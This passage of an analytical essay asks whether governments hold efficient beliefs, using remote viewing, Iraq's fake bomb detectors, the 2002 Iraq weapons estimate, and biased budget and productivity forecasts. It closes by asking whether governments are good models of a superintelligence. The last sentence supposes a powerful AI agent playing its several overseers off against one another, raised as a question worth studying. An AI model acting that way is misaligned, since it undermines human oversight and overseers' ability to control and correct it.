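In August 1972 the CIA paid $874 for a demonstration at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contractor in California, where a man appeared to describe objects that CIA staff had hidden. By October the CIA had committed another $50,000. *Parapsychology in Intelligence* (Kress, 1977) is an account by the physicist who managed the project. Work on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe places one has never visited, continued under several agencies until 1995, by which time it was called Stargate.

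Officials argued about it from the start. Two CIA offices paid for research, but staff at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gathered specially to debunk the results. One dispute concerned a machine that chose at random between four states. Guessing should have given a score of about 25%, but one subject scored 29% over more than 2,500 trials. Two CIA reviewers suspected that the machine wasn't random. Kress had the data reanalysed, which showed no sign of that, and then had the subject retested. The subject scored over 28% in another 2,500 trials, which would happen by luck less than once in 3,000 attempts. The reviewers answered that there must be some other flaw but that it wasn't worth finding. They were probably right about the flaw, but their answer wasn't going to persuade anyone who already believed the results.

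The believers were no stricter in judging evidence. Kress gave a subject named Pat Price the coordinates of a secret Soviet site that had a tall crane and four structures like oil derricks. Kress and his branch chief had agreed beforehand that Price must describe both. Price drew an impressive crane but never mentioned the derricks, so the two men relaxed the requirement. When Kress later asked about the derricks, Price said they were no longer there. New photographs showed all four, though two were partly dismantled.

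The government had plenty of warning. In 1988 the National Research Council, which advises it on science, found "no scientific justification" in 130 years of research for believing in such powers. *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology* quotes this finding and disputes it. The contractor, by then called SRI International, put the odds against its results being due to luck at 2 × 10²⁰ to 1, but such odds don't rule out a mistake in the method.

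The CIA commissioned an outside evaluation in 1995, and its two main reviewers disagreed. In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, Utts (1995) concluded that psychic functioning "has been well established". The psychologist Ray Hyman, who wrote *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena* (1995), was the panel's sceptic. Both accepted that the viewers had scored above chance in the laboratory, but objected that a single judge, apparently the lead researcher, had decided how well the descriptions matched the targets. This judge knew the viewers and the pictures well and might have picked up clues without realising it.

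The final report, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin 1995), found that no viewing had ever guided an intelligence operation. The agencies that had requested viewings rated 40 of them, with an average of 3.0 for accuracy, on a scale from 1 (best) to 6, and 3.5 for value, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Viewers and earlier managers had sometimes changed reports to fit what they already knew about the target, which made it impossible to tell what the viewing had contributed. The manager said the programme owed most of its clients to a mandate from Congress.

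It's doubtful that the United States government believed in remote viewing. Some officials did, and an internal CIA opinion called the evidence for unexplained abilities overwhelming. But remote viewing never became an official position, and an agency that assumed psychics could see inside Soviet buildings would have acted on their reports.

The best defence of the programme is that it was a cheap bet on a long shot. There was also a rival to worry about, since CIA's *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* covered reports of secret Soviet work in the same field. Suppose that a year of trials costs $1 million, that working psychics would be worth $1 billion, and that if they exist, each year has a 30% chance of proving it. An official who gives them a 1% chance of existing should expect the first year to be worth

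0.01 × 0.3 × $1 billion = $3 million

That is a good bet, but each failure makes success less likely. After four years without success, the official's 1% estimate should have fallen to about 0.24%. Another year is then worth only about $0.7 million, and the official should stop. Even a prize ten times as large would justify only ten years without success. Press reports in 1995 put the total cost at about $20 million, which is little for an intelligence budget. The early contracts were reasonable on these assumptions, but the programme's second decade is hard to defend.

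### Iraq's magic wands

The ADE 651 was a pistol grip with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to point at explosives. Siegel's *Iraq Counts on Magic Wands to Stop ISIS* (2015) reports that its British seller, James McCormick, had repackaged a device for finding golf balls. Iraq spent $85 million on the devices between 2007 and 2009. Machine Design's *“Inventor” of Fake Bomb Detector Headed to Jail, Finally* (2014) puts the price at $40,000 each, and StrategyPage (2013) puts it at up to $60,000, so Iraq must have bought well over a thousand.

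McCormick told Iraqi officials that the device used the same principles as dowsing, which should have warned them. The Interior Ministry's inspector general began an investigation in 2009. In 2010 Britain banned exports of the device and told Iraq that it didn't work. In 2013 a British court sentenced McCormick to ten years for fraud. General Jihad al-Jabiri, one of the main promoters of the device in Iraq, got four years for corruption (Corruption Tracker's *The worldwide fake bomb detector scam*). Seed Daily's *Iraq The deadly bomb detector fraud* reports that the inspector general implicated at least eight senior officials. Sandboxx's *The ADE 651 bomb detector was one of the worst cases* repeats allegations that kickbacks led officials to suppress the inquiry.

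Guards at the checkpoints believed the detector wands worked, or at least acted on that assumption, since they used them to decide which cars to search. Senior officials may not have believed it, because an official who takes a bribe to buy a detector doesn't need an opinion about whether it works.

Honest guards could easily have failed to notice that the wands didn't work. If one car in 100,000 carries a bomb and a guard checks 300 cars a day, the guard will meet a bomb about once a year, and a wand that never reacts will be right about all the rest. If the antenna does swing, which takes only a slight tilt of the hand, and the search finds nothing, the guard has lost five minutes. If a bomb gets through, it may explode miles away after passing several checkpoints, so nobody knows whose wand missed it. Guards could therefore learn almost nothing from daily use. In a proper test, which would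 have taken an afternoon, someone would hide explosives in one of ten identical boxes and a guard would use the wand to pick a box. Over twenty rounds, a useless wand would find the right box about twice.

At McCormick's trial, prosecutors pointed to bombs that had got past the detectors and hit the foreign and justice ministries. According to Harris Online, two truck bombs that passed through several checkpoints killed 155 and 127 people. Nobody knows how many of those people a sniffer dog or a careful search would have saved. A fake detector might also deter a bomber who believes it works, but this became much less likely once newspapers had reported the fraud. Iraqi forces still kept using the wands until 2016, when a bomb in Baghdad's Karrada district killed hundreds of people.

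### The 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. Such estimates usually took three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in under three weeks because Congress was about to vote on war. According to the declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Most agencies also thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate was fully an official position, but unlike Lysenko's doctrine it included the dissenting views.

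The nuclear dispute was mainly about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

| | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably not | Not proven |

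The Department of Energy had the government's centrifuge experts, and the State Department's bureau relied on their advice. But the Department of Energy accepted the majority's conclusion because of other evidence. Air Force intelligence dissented on another point: the majority thought Iraq was probably building a small drone to spread germs, while the Air Force thought it was mainly for reconnaissance. All three dissents proved right. The government had the correct answers on file from the departments that knew most about the subject, but it did not act on them.

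The belief was sincere. The WMD Commission (2005), appointed by President Bush, concluded that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's weapons before the war, but that they had reported what they believed. The troops who invaded in March 2003 carried heavy chemical protection suits, which would make little sense if the government had been pretending. That August, CIA director Tenet (2003) was still saying "We stand by the judgments in the NIE".

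It was also reasonable to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein had run secret weapons programmes before 1991 and lied about them, and the agencies had underestimated how advanced the nuclear programme was. The mistake was to state a suspicion as fact. Much of the case on germ weapons came from a single defector, code-named Curveball, to whom American intelligence had no direct access. A CIA officer later described warning Tenet against relying on Curveball, though Tenet did not recall it (Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*).

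UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes. Many analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception. That was partly reasonable, but finding nothing should still have made them less confident that the weapons existed. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the weapons exist, and that inspectors have a 50% chance of finding them if they do. When the inspectors find nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 82%, and after a second search of the same kind to about 69%. An analyst whose confidence doesn't fall must think the inspectors had no chance of finding the weapons even if they existed, which would make the inspections pointless.

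Readers outside the government got a firmer version. The secret summary began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public paper, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the words that the public version lacked. The public paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it left out the State Department's written dissent.

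The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. People disagree about how much the estimate was to blame. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted in 2004 that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information (Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*). But senators had to ask for the estimate in September 2002, when the administration was already making its case for confronting Iraq. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that a later Senate inquiry found some of the administration's inaccurate statements had no basis in the agencies' judgments. The president's operative assumption may therefore not have depended much on the official position. The belief ended after the invasion, when American teams could search the whole country and found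 no stockpiles.

### Why the beliefs lasted

Soviet biologists kept quiet out of fear, and Iraqi officials probably did so for money. Secrecy kept outside scientists from examining Stargate for years, and it kept the American public from reading the dissents on Iraq until July 2003. Deference to a leader mattered most in the Soviet case, where Lysenko's opponents lost the argument as soon as they learned what Stalin thought.

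But none of these alone is enough to sustain a false belief. The Soviet atomic bomb project was secret, it answered to the same dictator, and its scientists had good reason to be afraid. It succeeded because it faced a test whose failure nobody could explain away. Everyone present would know if the bomb didn't explode, whereas a poor harvest has many possible causes, and Lysenko could always blame sabotage. Price could say that the derricks had gone. Iraqi guards rarely found out which bombs they had missed. The inspectors in Iraq came closest to providing a real test, but many analysts had decided in advance to disregard a negative result.

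It matters which kind of mistake a critic is pointing to. Stalin and the American analysts were sincerely wrong, and their governments chose badly as a result. McCormick's fraud is good evidence that some Iraqi officials were pursuing their own goals at the state's expense, but we can infer little from it about what Iraq believed. Stargate, in its early years, wasn't clearly a mistake of either kind. A government that funds enough long shots will have some failures that look ridiculous, and one that has none is probably too cautious.

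### The trouble with striking cases

These four cases are famous because they are strange, so we can't infer from them how common such beliefs are. If one government had 20 absurd positions among 10,000 and another had 2,000, a writer looking for four could find them in either. To compare the governments, we would have to sample positions at random or collect forecasts before the outcomes were known, as researchers have done with intelligence forecasts.

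The bias runs in both directions. Striking failures get inquiries and films, while correct estimates get little attention. The WMD Commission's letter to the president also mentioned "some solid intelligence successes", which hardly anyone remembers. On the other hand, nobody can list the errors that remain undiscovered. Governments that investigate themselves and publish the results will also look more foolish than governments that don't, and the evidence against the American agencies comes largely from their own files.

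American intelligence on Ukraine is a counterexample. In the autumn of 2021 the United States began warning its allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion. Many independent experts thought President Putin was bluffing. The French military's intelligence service expected the cost to deter Russia, and Ukraine's own president complained that the warnings were causing panic. Some reporters cited Iraq as a reason to doubt the warnings. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. American officials had correctly predicted the invasion for months, against most outside opinion, but many of them wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

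## Whether outsiders can predict official errors and find better policies

Studying routine forecasts avoids the bias of picking famous failures, because officials write the forecasts down before anyone knows the outcome. If an observer could have predicted the direction of the errors from information available at the time, the forecasts were inefficient relative to that observer. Policy choices are harder to test than forecasts, because the observer has to name a policy that would have served the government's own goals better.

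### A test for predictable errors

The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a simple test in 1969. Let a be a forecast and x the outcome, and fit a straight line to a set of past forecasts and outcomes:

x = α + βa + e

Here e is whatever the line leaves unexplained. If the forecasts are efficient, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1, so the best guess of the outcome is the forecast itself. Suppose a finance ministry has forecast growth for four years:

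| Forecast | Outcome | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The best-fitting line has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. An observer therefore has no reason to adjust a forecast of 1%, but should expect growth of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5% when the ministry forecasts 4%. The further the forecast rises above 1%, the more the ministry overstates growth.

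A ministry's forecasts can be right on average and still fail, like those of the weather service that forecast 12 degrees every day. If every outcome had been 0.75 points higher, the average outcome would have matched the average forecast, but the slope would still have been 0.5.

Four years prove very little, so researchers check whether the intercept and slope differ from 0 and 1 by more than luck would explain. They can also add other things the observer knew, such as a private forecast b:

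x = α + βa + γb + e

If γ is not 0, the private forecast contained useful information that the ministry missed. A ministry may therefore pass the simple test and still be inefficient relative to someone who reads the private forecasts.

### Deficits that were always about to disappear

Official budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, Frankel (2011) compared forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table shows the average error.

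| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by | Growth too high by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

American and British forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits. Their officials repeatedly and wrongly forecast that the deficit would disappear.

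Frankel also tested whether the state of the economy helped predict the errors. When GDP was on its long-run trend, three-year budget forecasts were too high by about 1.36% of GDP, and each 1% by which GDP exceeded the trend added another 0.29 percentage points. In a boom that put GDP 2% above trend, an observer should have expected an error of 1.36 + 2 × 0.29 = 1.94% of GDP. The state of the economy explained only 9% of the variation in these errors, so the observer could probably have predicted the direction of the error but would have had little idea of its size. Booms are also easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, but an observer could have corrected for the average bias without knowing whether there was a boom.

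Deficit limits made the forecasts worse. Countries that use the euro promise to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found that their forecasts were especially optimistic during booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of them forecast deficits under 3% every year until the crisis of 2010, even while running larger ones. A finance minister who had to show a deficit below 3% could cut spending or raise the growth forecast, and raising the forecast was politically easier.

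The officials may not have believed their own forecasts. Frankel mentions that some planners may knowingly set an ambitious target because they expect spending to creep up and the target still limits how far it rises. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. The forecast was badly wrong, and the outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size, but it helped the administration persuade Congress to pass the tax cuts it wanted.

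Official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average. Canada may have forecast cautiously to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, which Frankel credits to a reform in 2000 that had independent expert panels estimate the country's long-run trends. But some of the Chilean forecasts in the data were made before the panels existed, so the panels can't explain the whole record.

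### The British productivity forecasts

Britain's official forecasts have shown a similar bias, even though an independent body produces them. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has done so since 2010, and a committee of three economists takes responsibility for the forecasts. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that the law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Even so, it has repeatedly overestimated growth in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour.

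*Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) describes how this happened. British productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after it. The OBR kept forecasting a recovery that didn't come. It cut its forecast of long-run growth by 0.6 percentage points in November 2017 and by 0.1 in March 2020, which left it at about 1.25%, roughly halfway between the two decades' averages. By March 2025 the OBR acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that successive forecasts had been too optimistic. That November, in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), it cut the figure by 0.3 points to 1.0%.

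Some outsiders saw this in advance, not just in hindsight. Prospect's *Productivity growth* (2016) raised the possibility that the OBR was too optimistic a year before the largest cut, and Thwaites and Christensen called the 2025 cut overdue six weeks before it came. But other outsiders made the opposite mistake or risked making it. Capital Economics' *Is the OBR too gloomy?* said that new, lower forecasts would probably prove too pessimistic, and IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* argued that another cut would be premature. With enough commentators on both sides, some will always turn out to be right, so a few correct calls are weak evidence that outsiders can predict official errors.

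According to NIESR's *The Missing Link*, most other forecasters made the same error as the OBR after 2010, largely because they expected productivity growth to return to its old average. The OBR's misses are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be, because they largely repeat one mistake, which was to assume this recovery. So in its early years the OBR was probably about as good as a well-informed observer. Its forecast became harder to defend as the evidence built up. Outside the pandemic, productivity growth had not averaged more than 1% over any five-year period since 2008, and by 2025 most other forecasters, including the Bank of England, expected lower growth in productivity than the OBR did.

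Someone who correctly predicted the cut could still have been wrong about the budget. Thwaites and Christensen estimated that a cut of 0.2 points would leave a gap of £14 billion in the public finances in 2029–30. The actual cut was larger, but the OBR also forecast higher wages and inflation than before, which bring in more tax. Before counting any new policies, its borrowing forecast for that year rose by only £6 billion.

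Not every error is a sign of inefficiency. In November 2025 the OBR based its energy prices on market expectations, which had fallen since March. Prices then rose sharply in 2026 and, according to OBR (2026), helped to push up the forecast for borrowing. Few people could have predicted in November whether prices would turn out higher or lower than the OBR assumed, and anyone who could have done so could have profited by trading gas.

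### Forecasts that outsiders could not see

The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forecast inflation and output for its policymakers and keep the figures confidential for about five years. Romer and Romer, in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared these forecasts with commercial ones. Their regressions showed that the best way to predict inflation from both was to put nearly all the weight on the Fed's forecast and almost none on the commercial one. Commercial forecasters seemed to understand that the Fed's forecasts were better, because they revised their own when a change in interest rates gave them a clue to what the Fed expected.

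The Fed's advantage over commercial forecasters has shrunk since 1991, when Romer and Romer's data ended. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed was better only at forecasting inflation, and only over very short periods. Both the Fed and the commercial forecasters also lost much of their lead over naive methods, such as assuming that next year will resemble this one. According to *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions*, the Fed's earlier advantage in forecasting economic activity disappears if recessions are left out. This is a serious qualification, but the advantage still matters because a central bank needs good forecasts most in a recession.

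One part of a government can also be inefficient relative to another. The Congressional Budget Office forecasts the federal budget for Congress, and Fed staff make their own forecasts. Croushore and van Norden, in *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC*, found that the Fed's forecasts contain useful information missing from the Congressional Budget Office's. Congress therefore debated the budget for years at a time without information that the Fed had.

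### How well intelligence analysts forecast

Intelligence analysts mostly forecast events, so calibration is the natural test. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned the forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts determined what had happened.

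The analysts did well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies was about 13 percentage points. Most of the gap came from excessive caution. Mandel and Barnes found that they could reduce it to about 4 points by replacing each probability f with

t = f^2.2 ÷ (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

This turns 75% into about 92% and 25% into about 8%. An observer with the unit's record could have predicted the direction of its errors, because events the analysts called likely were usually more likely than they said. But Mandel and Barnes chose the exponent of 2.2 to fit these same forecasts, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

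The caution may have been deliberate. It was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because a confident forecast that fails harms an analyst more than a timid one that succeeds. The high accuracy needs qualifying because the analysts wrote their own forecasts and some were easy, such as that two countries would very probably not start a war in the next six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, although a rough allowance for these made little difference. Their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), started from 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and too much caution. Most agencies can't make this comparison because they don't keep track of their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*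 (2021).

### Volunteers against analysts with secrets

Testing whether outsiders can predict better than officials requires asking them the same questions. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. IARPA scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared penalty used in the accuracy argument for coherence. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

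The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best methods beat the average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%. The project randomly assigned people to different conditions to estimate what helped. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did putting people in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added about 35%. The most successful formula pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, much like the correction for the cautious Canadians. This adjustment also helps when two agencies each hold one weak warning of an attack.

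Meanwhile, American intelligence analysts were trading in a classified prediction market. Participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Both work for the company that grew out of the project, but they note that nobody compared individual volunteers with individual analysts.

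People often misread this result as a victory of gifted amateurs over intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that the project combined its volunteers' forecasts with a sophisticated formula, while the analysts used a market with few traders. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse. Some analysts may have been trading for fun on subjects they knew little about.

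Still, a draw is a poor result for analysts with access to intercepted messages, and the agencies could have applied better statistics to their forecasts. On these questions, American intelligence was inefficient relative to an observer with many volunteers and the right formula, though probably not relative to an ordinary newspaper reader.

The agencies' written reports are harder to score because it is unclear what they forecast. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed data on 99 questions. Five experienced analysts had given their own probabilities, then read a classified report on the subject and estimated the probability it implied.

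| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.19 |
| Reader's own opinion before reading the report | 0.19 |
| Reader's estimate of what the report implied | 0.25 |
| Reader's own opinion after reading the report | 0.15 |

The probabilities that readers took from the reports were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. But the readers' own forecasts improved after reading, so the reports probably contained useful information. The wording seems to have been the problem. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. One reader may take the phrase "violence cannot be ruled out" to mean 10% and another 60%. An agency that writes this way avoids the charge of bias only because it has not clearly stated a belief.

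### What governments pay to save a life

The most striking evidence about choices concerns safety. An earlier example used invented air-safety and health agencies that paid different amounts to save a life, but the real differences are much larger. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions, and worked out what each cost per year of life saved, in 1993 dollars.

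| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost billions of dollars per year of life saved. In 1996, Tengs and John Graham estimated how many more lives the country could save by moving money between measures. They studied 185 measures, on which Americans spent $21.4 billion a year and which saved about 56,700 lives a year. For each measure, they estimated how widely it was already used and what it would cost to extend it. Spending the same money on the measures that saved the most lives per dollar would have saved about 60,200 more lives each year.

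That would have more than doubled the number of lives saved, but the estimate does not show that any one official chose badly, because much of the spending was private and no office controlled both hospital budgets and factory emissions. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman objected that people were using the figure to blame environmental rules for 60,000 deaths a year. Most of the environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so scrapping them would free no money. Their objection answers that accusation well, but it does less to undermine the estimate itself, which counted money that people were already spending.

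On paper, American government departments now agree fairly closely about what a life is worth. They use a "value of a statistical life", derived from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's 2025 guidance used that value, in 2024 prices. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used $7.4 million in 2006 prices, or about $11.5 million after inflation.

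The two official positions differ by only about a fifth, while the prices implied by actual rules have differed more than a hundredfold. Even when officials agree on a value, an agency may not use it. In January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. The agency can still consider those benefits, but the dollar total includes costs and counts these benefits as zero. An uncertain benefit is rarely worth exactly nothing, so an observer can predict that the total will understate the rule's benefits.

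### Projects that cost more than expected

Governments also decide what to build using cost estimates that are predictably too low. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than the estimate used to decide whether to build them. After adjusting for inflation, overruns averaged about 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

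An observer who knew only this record of cost overruns could have improved on an official estimate of £1 billion for a new railway by adding 45%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that such a lasting bias must be deliberate, because honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. In their view, promoters understate costs to get their projects approved.

Costs can also exceed estimates because governments choose the option that looks cheapest. Suppose a government compares two possible routes for a road. Each would really cost £100 million, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be £80 million or £120 million. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is £80 million, so the average estimate for the chosen route is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = £90 million. The road then costs £10 million more than expected on average, even though every engineer was honest and unbiased.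 Critics of Flyvbjerg have also pointed out that projects often grow after approval. If a city adds two stations to its planned railway, part of the extra cost pays for those stations.

Neither explanation makes the final cost less predictable, and the British Treasury has told departments since 2003 to add an allowance for optimism. The allowance works only as long as promoters don't adjust to it. A promoter who knows the Treasury will add 45% can submit an even lower figure.

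### Goals the critic left out

A policy that looks wasteful may serve a goal the critic didn't count. Many people think it is worse for a factory to poison its neighbours than for a patient to die of a disease nobody caused, because the neighbours never consented to the risk. Rules on toxins also protect wildlife and prevent non-fatal illnesses, which a count of life-years leaves out.

These are real goals, but a government would have to value them very highly to justify the differences. The median measure against toxins cost about 147 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure. To justify that, a government would have to value a year lost to pollution at 147 times a year lost to disease, or value the other benefits enough to make up the difference, and few governments would say publicly that they do. Comparisons within one type of risk are more convincing because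 they mostly avoid questions of fairness and consent. In Tengs and colleagues' data, chlorinating drinking water cost about $3,100 per year of life saved, while a standard for chloroform emissions from pulp mills cost about $99 billion.

Sometimes the other goal is public. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the health service should pay for new medicines. For years it normally accepted medicines costing up to £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service could gain a healthy year elsewhere for about £13,000. On that estimate, spending £30 million on a medicine that costs £30,000 per healthy year gains 1,000 healthy years, but other patients lose about 2,300. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000. If its only goal was health,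 this made a bad policy worse. But the change was part of a deal to avoid American tariffs on British medicines, so a critic would also have to show that protecting those exports was not worth the lost health.

Winning votes is a more awkward goal for the critic, because a minister who keeps a useless safety rule for its popularity may be pursuing re-election efficiently. The critic can accept this and still say that the government is failing at the goals it announces. But the critic can't use the minister's private goal to excuse the policy while using the public goal to explain it.

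### Policies that nobody could have chosen

Politicians often reply that the better policy was impossible, and sometimes they are right. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. A standard that saves few lives per dollar may therefore be the best choice the law allows the EPA. An observer can still criticize Congress for not writing a better law.

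The reply is weaker when the government created the obstacle itself. Ministers who forecast their own budgets may be unable to resist pressure for good news, but they can hand the job to somebody else. Chile did this in 2000 and then saved much of its income from high copper prices between 2003 and 2008, when many richer countries were running deficits. Those countries could have made the same reform. To judge a government fairly, we therefore need to know who could have made the change and when. A finance minister may have had no good option in the week before a budget, but the same government had several years to set up an independent panel.

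### Where governments come close

National weather services are probably the government bodies that come closest to epistemic efficiency. Researchers who study judgment use weather forecasters as their standard example of good calibration, and most people who disagree with tomorrow's rain forecast should trust the forecast. The Federal Reserve's staff have been close to efficient relative to commercial forecasters when predicting inflation over the next few months. The Canadian analysts were close to efficient relative to a reader who had not studied their record. Finance ministries are usually far from efficient when they forecast their own deficits three years ahead.

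The better forecasters answer similar questions many times, soon learn whether they were right, and have superiors who seldom gain from a particular answer. The OBR is independent and checks its record every year, but it waits five years to learn whether a five-year forecast was right, and by then it has made several more forecasts on the same assumption. The governments in Frankel's data learned the outcome just as slowly and also had a reason to prefer good news.

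There is much less evidence that governments choose efficiently. The most promising cases are offices with one budget and one measurable goal, such as a road-safety office that ranks junctions by the number of deaths it could prevent per dollar. An outsider would struggle to improve on that list without local knowledge. Outsiders can much more easily find improvements that involve two departments, because each department may be spending its own budget well but neither has the authority to transfer money to the other.

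## What follows if governments are not efficient

The complaint that states "believe all kinds of wacky stuff" is often part of a larger argument about machines:

1. Governments hold false and contradictory beliefs.
2. An efficient agent would not hold such beliefs where they matter to its goals.
3. So governments are not efficient.
4. So governments are poor models of a superintelligence.

The third step is true, but the first two don't support it well, and the fourth is a weaker claim than people often think.

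### Testing the steps

The first step is clearly true of governments' official positions, but less often true of the assumptions they act on. The Soviet state, for example, used modern physics to build an atomic bomb even though its official philosophy conflicted with that physics.

The second step conflates false beliefs with contradictory ones. An efficient agent can hold any number of false beliefs, as long as nobody can predict which way they are wrong.

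Contradictory estimates are more damaging, because they rule out epistemic efficiency, at least relative to anyone who has seen both. Suppose the two ministries' estimates of the chance of a flood, 0.3 and 0.1, both count as the government's own. If the government were epistemically efficient, an observer who knew both figures would have no reason to think either too high or too low, and so would have to give the flood a probability of both 0.3 and 0.1. But whatever the observer's own estimate is, at least one of the ministries must look wrong.

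Incoherent beliefs don't rule out instrumental efficiency. In an earlier example, a $40 million flood wall was a bad buy on either ministry's figure, so the disagreement did no harm. Removing a contradiction can also take more effort than it is worth, as when two ministries spend six months agreeing on a number that no decision depends on. The second step allows for this because it covers only beliefs that matter to the agent's goals. A critic who lists a government's odd beliefs therefore also has to show that they matter to its goals.

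The third step is easier to establish directly, with evidence that doesn't depend on whether a government is a single believer. Observers could have predicted that finance ministries' forecasts of deficits three years ahead would be too optimistic. American agencies could have saved more lives with the same money.

The fourth step depends on what "superintelligence" means. Arbital's entry on efficiency says that an agent efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, is almost surely superintelligent. If superintelligence just means efficiency of that kind, governments don't have it. But if a superintelligence is any machine far better than people at most tasks, somebody has to show that such a machine would be efficient.

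One commenter on the entry tried to prove that people could never find a bias that a superintelligence had missed, because it would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than people at predicting its own errors. The premise about predicting its own errors is doubtful. KataGo is far better than people at Go, yet an amateur who knows about the rings can predict a mistake that KataGo fails to predict. A defender can reply that a general superintelligence could study its own record, which KataGo cannot do. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future machines and doesn't follow from their being very capable.

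Even if a superintelligence would be efficient and governments are not, governments could still be good models of it in other ways, because a model only has to resemble its target in the respects being studied. For example, someone who wants to know whether a powerful agent with several overseers will play them off against one another might learn a lot from how ministries treat parliamentary committees.

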